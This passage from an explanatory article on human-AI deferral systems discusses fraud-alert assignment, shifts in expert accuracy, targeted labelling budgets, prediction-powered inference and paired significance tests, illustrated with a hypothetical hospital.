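Banks also tend to have one human decision per case, because an automatic filter flags suspicious applications and one analyst reviews each alert. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) presents DeCCaF, a deferral system designed for this setting. A classifier estimates the probability of fraud, and a second model estimates whether a particular analyst would be right. The second model covers the whole team, so it can use what it learns from one analyst's decisions to predict another's.

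DeCCaF gives more weight in training to cases where a mistake costs more. In the main scenario, rejecting a legitimate customer costs 0.057 times as much as accepting a fraudulent one. The bank should therefore reject an application if the probability of fraud is above 0.057/1.057, or 5.4%.

The system also assigns each batch of alerts as a whole, because analysts have limited time. Suppose Ana and Ben can each take one of two alerts. Ana has a 95% chance of being right on the first and 90% on the second, while Ben's chances are 90% and 60%. If Ana takes the first alert, where she is most accurate, Ben must take the second, and they make 1.55 correct decisions on average. Swapping the alerts raises the average to 1.80.

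Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF with nine analysts and a classifier sharing the alerts about equally. The table shows the cost of errors per 100 alerts in the main cost scenario, where a missed fraud costs 1. Its two columns differ in how many legitimate applications the filter flags.

| Method | Filter flags 5% | Filter flags 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier decides every alert | 4.58 | 4.01 |
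| Random assignment | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Deferral with a separate model for each analyst | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| DeCCaF | 3.40 | 3.19 |

DeCCaF clearly beat the separate models in five of six combinations of costs and filters. In the sixth, it was not reliably better than random assignment. When false alarms had the lowest cost, the models of the analysts were worse than chance at ranking decisions by how likely they were to be right.

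These tests simulate both the analysts and the random assignment that produced their past decisions. Each analyst's chance of error depends on the application and the filter's score. The one million applications are also artificial, although their generator was trained on anonymised real ones.

The biggest difference from a real bank is that every training case has a true label. A bank that rejects an application usually cannot find out whether it was fraudulent. According to the published error rates for the main scenario with the 5% filter, the simulated analysts wrongly rejected 25.0% of alerts and wrongly accepted 1.9%, for a total error rate of 26.9%. They accepted 65.6% of alerts. A bank that saw outcomes only for these accepted alerts would calculate an error rate of 1.9/65.6, or 2.9%.

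The share of fraud among alerts would also appear to be 2.9%, when it is really 11.3%. The threshold for rejection is 5.4%, so a classifier trained on the visible outcomes could accept a typical alert that it should reject.

### Old predictions from an expert who has changed

An archive can also be misleading if the human has changed since making the predictions. Suppose the radiologist was wrong on 30% of cases when she made most of the 98,000 readings, but is now wrong on only 10%. The hospital estimates the 10% rate from recent diagnoses and uses it to correct all the readings for class-dependent noise.

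Suppose 95% of patients with a certain kind of X-ray have pneumonia, but the radiologist used to diagnose it in only 68% of them. The correction raises the estimated pneumonia rate to (0.68 − 0.10)/0.80, or 72.5%. The classifier therefore appears less accurate than the radiologist, who is now right 90% of the time, so the hospital defers to her. The error rate on these patients is then 10% instead of the 5% the classifier could achieve. Adding more old readings would not fix this, because the estimate would stay near 72.5%.

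Mou and colleagues studied faster changes, such as fatigue during a working day. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases read correctly fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. But only 18 of the 2,571 people who labelled the CIFAR-10H photographs lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session.

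For the main experiment, the researchers chose three of these 18 and simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell in the same way over 50 images. An ordinary deferral system pooled all the training data and ignored the order of the images. A second system learned a separate deferral score for each of the 50 positions. A third used a recurrent network, which carries information from one image to the next, and received feedback on whether the expert had been right on deferred images.

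| Simulated expert's accuracy | Ignores time | Score for each position | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapses late in the session | 90.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% |
| Drops sharply, then recovers | 91.5% | 93.5% | 93.7% |
| Changes gradually | 93.9% | 94.9% | 94.8% |

When the researchers replayed the three people's real answers, the recurrent network's gains were similar, at 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last was too small to distinguish from chance. In a test on chest X-rays, a simulated radiologist's accuracy varied over a working week, and both time-aware systems again did better. The researchers had exaggerated those changes, so the result shows that the systems can follow an expert whose accuracy changes a lot, but it doesn't show how much a hospital would gain.

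Most of the benefit came from learning when the expert usually does well or badly. Feedback added at most 0.36 points in the main experiment. But a learned pattern can go out of date. When the researchers extended the sequences by ten images and made the third expert 10 percentage points less accurate than at the end of training, the recurrent network did 1.6 points worse than the system that ignored time. The system with a score for each position reused its last score and stayed slightly ahead.

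These experiments cover changes within a session or a week, and every training image has a true label. Detecting a change in her accuracy over an archive that spans years would require confirmed diagnoses from each period. If the hospital's 2,000 diagnoses were spread evenly over ten years, there would be 200 per year, and an estimated error rate of 20% would have a standard error of 2.8 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a fall from 30% to 10%, but not to learn how her accuracy has changed on many kinds of X-ray.

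Once a deferral system is running, it can create selective labels of its own. Mou and colleagues note that the system gets feedback on the expert only from the cases it defers, so if it rarely defers, it cannot detect that a tired expert has recovered. They suggest deferring occasionally just to collect feedback. Alves and colleagues propose giving each analyst some randomly chosen cases, partly because sending the hardest cases to the best analysts would make those analysts look worse than they are.

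## Choosing which cases to label and measuring whether the extra data helped

A hospital that can still order confirmatory tests, or ask a panel to re-read old X-rays, can choose which cases get true labels next. Deferring to the radiologist changes the outcome only when the radiologist and the classifier disagree, and the hospital can identify those cases from the readings on file. It can therefore spend most of a small labeling budget on them.

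### Spending a budget on disagreements

Suppose the two disagree on 10% of X-rays, there are two possible diagnoses, and the hospital can afford 200 tests. If it picks patients at random from the whole archive, about 20 of the tests will be on X-rays where the two disagree. If it picks at random from the disagreements, all 200 tests will show which of the two was right. Sampling from the whole archive would take about 2,000 tests to cover that many disagreements.

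If the radiologist and the classifier are about equally accurate, 200 tests on randomly chosen cases from the archive estimate the difference between their error rates with a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. Using all 200 tests on cases where the two disagree reduces the standard error to 0.7 points. The advantage is smaller when disagreements are common. At the 34% disagreement rate in the earlier example, 200 targeted tests give the same precision as only about 590 random ones.

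The hospital should choose cases at random from the disagreements, because letting doctors pick the worrying ones would bring back selective labels. It can also give some cases a higher chance of selection than others, if it records each case's chance and weights that case's result by one over it. *Active Testing* (2021) applies this idea to measuring a model's error, and reports that a separate model for predicting the missing labels can be crucial to choosing cases well.

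Retraining the classifier changes which X-rays it and the radiologist disagree on. Suppose the first version disagrees with the radiologist on 10,000 X-rays and the second on 9,000, of which 6,000 are the same. The hospital can't use the 200 tests to tell who is right on the 3,000 new disagreements. If it also trained on those 200 cases, it can no longer use them to compare the classifier and the radiologist fairly on the other 6,000. If its original 2,000 diagnoses came from a random sample, they include about 60 of the new disagreements, which is a good reason to keep some of the budget for random cases.

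Tests on disagreements also cannot measure the system error itself. If the radiologist and the classifier are both wrong on 3% of the X-rays where they agree, these errors add 2.7 percentage points to the system error under every rejector. Another 200 tests on agreements would estimate that amount with a standard error of 1.1 points.

### Disagreement on Disagreements

Charusaie and colleagues proposed an algorithm called Disagreement on Disagreements (DoD), in which the word has two other meanings. The human "disagrees" with the true label when she makes a mistake, and the candidate rules for predicting her mistakes disagree with one another. The algorithm suits a hospital that has diagnoses but must ask its radiologist for readings:

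1. Start with a class of rules, each of which predicts from an X-ray whether she will misread it.
2. Draw X-rays until k of them divide the remaining rules, with at least one rule predicting a mistake and another predicting none.
3. Obtain her reading and the true diagnosis for those k X-rays.
4. Discard every rule that made a wrong prediction on any of them, then repeat steps 2 to 4 for a set number of rounds.
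5. Collect new X-rays that have a diagnosis but no reading. Use a surviving rule to fill in her mistakes, and choose a classifier and rejector that make no errors on the result.

For example, suppose an expert misreads every X-ray whose opacity score, between 0 and 1, is above some unknown cut-off. If she is right at 0.4 and wrong at 0.6, the rules that fit her readings differ only between those scores, so readings elsewhere would add no information. Each reading from the middle of the gap halves it, and ten readings can narrow the whole range to about a thousandth of its width. DoD picks at random within the gap, which is slower but still shrinks it by a similar proportion each round.

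A simpler algorithm would discard whole pairs of classifier and rejector instead of rules about the human, but Charusaie and colleagues show that it can get stuck. If the classifier and the radiologist are both right on an X-ray, one perfect system may defer it to the radiologist and another may not, and no number of readings will rule out either system.

To keep the system's error at or below ε, DoD needs a number of readings that grows as log(1/ε), while the bound for randomly chosen cases grows as log(1/ε)/ε². At ε = 1%, these expressions equal 4.6 and about 46,000. The number of readings DoD needs also grows with the VC dimension of the class of rules and with a disagreement coefficient, which measures how much of the population the rules still disagree on as they get close to the truth. The coefficient is small for a cut-off. It can be large if she errs only in a narrow band of scores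 containing 1% of patients, because finding the band takes about 100 readings.

The guarantee assumes that some classifier and rejector together make no errors and that some rule predicts the human's mistakes perfectly. These assumptions account for much of the improvement, and choosing the cases accounts only for the rest. By textbook theory, if a perfect rule exists, the number of random readings needed to find a good one grows as about 1/ε, which is 100 at ε = 1%.

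The algorithm is also fragile because it discards a rule after a single mistake. If the radiologist errs at random on 5% of the X-rays that the best rule marks as safe, the algorithm has a 99.4% chance of discarding that rule within 100 such readings. Charusaie and colleagues tested DoD on synthetic data in which the human was always wrong above a cut-off and always right below it. On that data, DoD needed fewer human predictions than joint or staged learning to reach a similar error.

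DoD reduces the number of human predictions needed, but the X-ray archive already has these predictions. Step 5 still needs on the order of 1/ε² true labels, ignoring logarithmic factors. The archive could instead run the first four steps by buying diagnoses for selected X-rays. If there were only two possible diagnoses and the archive found a rule that perfectly predicted the radiologist's mistakes, it would need to buy no more diagnoses, because it could recover the diagnosis for all 98,000 cases by reversing her reading wherever the rule predicts a mistake. Few hospitals could expect to find such a rule. Zhang and Chaudhuri's difference classifier only has to flag the cases where the cheap label might be wrong.

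### Buying fewer answers from several experts

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* also reduces the number of human predictions needed on cases whose true label is known. For each case, the method picks one expert at random, then randomly decides whether to request that expert's prediction. A request is more likely when the rejectors still under consideration differ more in their loss for choosing that expert. The method again weights each prediction by one over its chance of selection.

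On ten public datasets, the method was about as accurate as one that collected every expert's answer for each case. It collected 35–40% as many answers on most two-class datasets and less than 30% as many on datasets with more classes. Part of this reduction is automatic because the method never collects more than one answer per case. The tests simulated one expert per class, so it could collect at most 50% of the answers with two classes and 4% with 26.

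### Estimating the system error with guessed labels

Cases without a true label can also help measure a finished system's error. Let ℓ be 1 if the system gets a case wrong and 0 otherwise. The average of ℓ over held-out fully observed cases estimates this error, but the estimate is imprecise when there are few such cases.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, add the other cases by guessing their labels. The hospital calculates a guessed loss, g, by comparing the system's answer with the guessed label. It then uses the fully observed cases, where it can calculate both losses, to correct the result:

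estimated system error = (average of g over n_u cases) + (average of ℓ − g over n_l cases).

Here n_u and n_l count only held-out cases. As in the training loss of Chen, Sankararaman and colleagues, the correction removes the bias from the guesses if the labelled cases are a random sample. Bad guesses can still make the estimate noisier, because its variance is

Var(ℓ − g)/n_l + Var(g)/n_u.

Suppose a system is wrong on 10% of cases, and the hospital has held back 1,000 fully observed cases and 20,000 without a diagnosis. The guessed labels come from a source whose mistakes are independent of the system's. The next table shows the standard error of each estimate in percentage points.

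| Guessed labels that are wrong | True labels alone | With guessed labels | With tuned weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.95 | 1.59 | 0.92 |

In the first row, Var(ℓ − g) is 0.020 and Var(g) is 0.103, and the guesses make the estimate as precise as about 3,600 true labels would. In the second row, the variances are 0.242 and 0.224, and the hospital would do just as well with 350 true labels and no guesses. The guesses stop helping once about 9% of them are wrong.

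The last column multiplies g by a weight λ, chosen to minimise the variance. This weight is 0.80 in the first row and 0.15 in the second. *PPI++* (2023) introduced this version and describes its intervals as always improving on those from labelled data alone. According to a rule of thumb in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026), when cases without a true label are plentiful, the number of true labels needed falls by the squared correlation between ℓ and g, which is 81% in the first row and 6% in the second.

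That "always" holds only for large samples, because the hospital has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the tuned estimate beats true labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n_l − 2), which is 0.03 with 1,000 labels and 0.24 with 20. The correlation in the second row is 0.25, so with 20 labels the tuned version would barely improve on true labels alone. The threshold is only a rough guide here, because errors are not normally distributed. Mani and colleagues also found that the tuned version tends to give intervals that are too narrow unless λ and the error are estimated on separate halves of the labels.

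### Using the radiologist's readings as the guesses

The radiologist's readings are the most obvious source of guessed labels, but a good deferral system should be more accurate than the radiologist. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if the source of the guesses is no more accurate than the system it judges, no unbiased method can cut the number of true labels needed by more than half, however many guesses there are. They were writing about language models as judges, but the proof also covers human judges.

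Without the correction, judging systems by how often they agree with a radiologist's readings can reverse their ranking. Suppose the radiologist is wrong on 30% of X-rays, one system on 20% and another on 10%, and both systems err only where she does. If only two diagnoses are possible, the first system agrees with her on 90% of X-rays and the second on 80%, so the less accurate system scores higher.

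On deferred cases, the reading would again be compared with itself, so the guessed loss would always be zero. A better choice for g is the probability that the radiologist is wrong, which the hospital could estimate from her past mistakes on similar X-rays.

It also has to keep some readings out of training. A system trained on an X-ray and its reading may agree with that reading more often than with readings of new X-rays. The correction comes from held-out cases, so it would then not match the average it is supposed to correct.

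### Evaluating several models at once

In *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025) estimate the missing labels by combining the scores of several classifiers. Their method, semi-supervised model evaluation (SSME), runs expectation-maximisation on labelled and unlabelled cases together, a combination that Kerrigan and colleagues did not test. It assumes that the classifiers' scores follow one distribution for sick patients and another for healthy ones. After fitting both distributions, it draws a label for each unlabelled patient from the estimated probability that the patient is sick, and calculates each classifier's accuracy. It repeats this many times and averages the results.

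The main tests covered hospital records, online comments and molecules. With 20 labelled and 1,000 unlabelled cases, SSME estimated accuracy to within 1.5 percentage points on average, compared with 3.4 for the next-best method. Across all tasks and measures, its error was 5.1 times lower than with the labelled cases alone. The advantage shrank with more labels, from a 5.6-fold reduction in error with 20 labels to 3.0-fold with 50 and 1.6-fold with 100.

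The imaginary hospital, with 2,000 diagnoses, would probably improve the estimate of its overall error rate only a little. Its estimates for small groups, such as the 100 kinds of X-ray with 20 diagnoses each in the earlier example, might improve more. In a test on hospital records with 20 labels in total, SSME reduced the error of group estimates by a factor of 5.3 for sex, 2.6 for race and 2.4 for age.

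SSME would not help train a rejector for the sharp and blurred X-rays, because it applies one relationship between scores and labels to every group. Unlike prediction-powered inference, SSME does not use the labelled cases to remove the bias that results when its model is wrong.

### A test with and without the extra cases

A hospital can find out whether its 98,000 readings helped by training two systems and comparing them:

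1. Before any training, set aside a random sample of fully observed cases.
2. Train system A on the remaining fully observed cases.
3. Train system B on the same cases plus those without a true label, with the same model classes and the same effort spent on tuning.
4. Run both systems on the held-out cases, using the recorded reading wherever a system defers.
5. Count the cases that only A gets right, a, and those that only B gets right, b.

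McNemar's test uses only these two counts. The difference is significant at the 5% level if (a − b)²/(a + b) exceeds 3.84. This is the standard test for comparing two classifiers on the same cases, according to *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020).

The number of held-out cases needed depends on how often exactly one system is right. Call that share q, and let δ be the difference in system error that the hospital wants to detect. The formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives for comparing two models on the same cases then becomes

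N = 7.85 · (q − δ²)/δ².

The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. These are the requirements for a difference of two percentage points.

| Cases that exactly one system gets right | Random held-out cases needed | True labels needed if all fall on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 970 | 40 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 190 |
| 20% | 3,920 | 780 |

Testing A and B on separate samples would take far more cases, about 3,840 per sample with error rates of 12% and 10%. In 40 comparisons of language models, Kotawala found that pairing reduced the required number by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala also warns against multiplying the per-group sample size from a common calculator by one minus the correlation between the systems. With three of the five tools compared, this gives about half the number needed.

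At q = 10%, the test would use nearly all of the hospital's 2,000 diagnoses and leave almost none for training. If the hospital held back 1,000 for the test, it could reliably detect only a difference of 2.8 points or more, so a non-significant result would not show that the readings were useless.

If there are two possible diagnoses, the hospital can use the approach in the last column of the table, which needs true labels only where the two systems' final answers differ. It could keep about 2,000 X-rays and their readings out of training, run both systems on them, and order tests for the 200 or so on which the answers differ. Prediction-powered inference, which uses the readings as guessed labels, would save much less. If the radiologist is right on 70% of the cases where A and B differ, it reduces the number of random cases that need labels from 1,950 to about 1,640.

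Two training runs on the same data can also produce different systems. The hospital should train each version several times from different random starting points before attributing the difference to the extra cases. A third version, trained on the 98,000 X-rays with their readings deleted, would show whether any improvement came from the radiologist's answers or just from more images.
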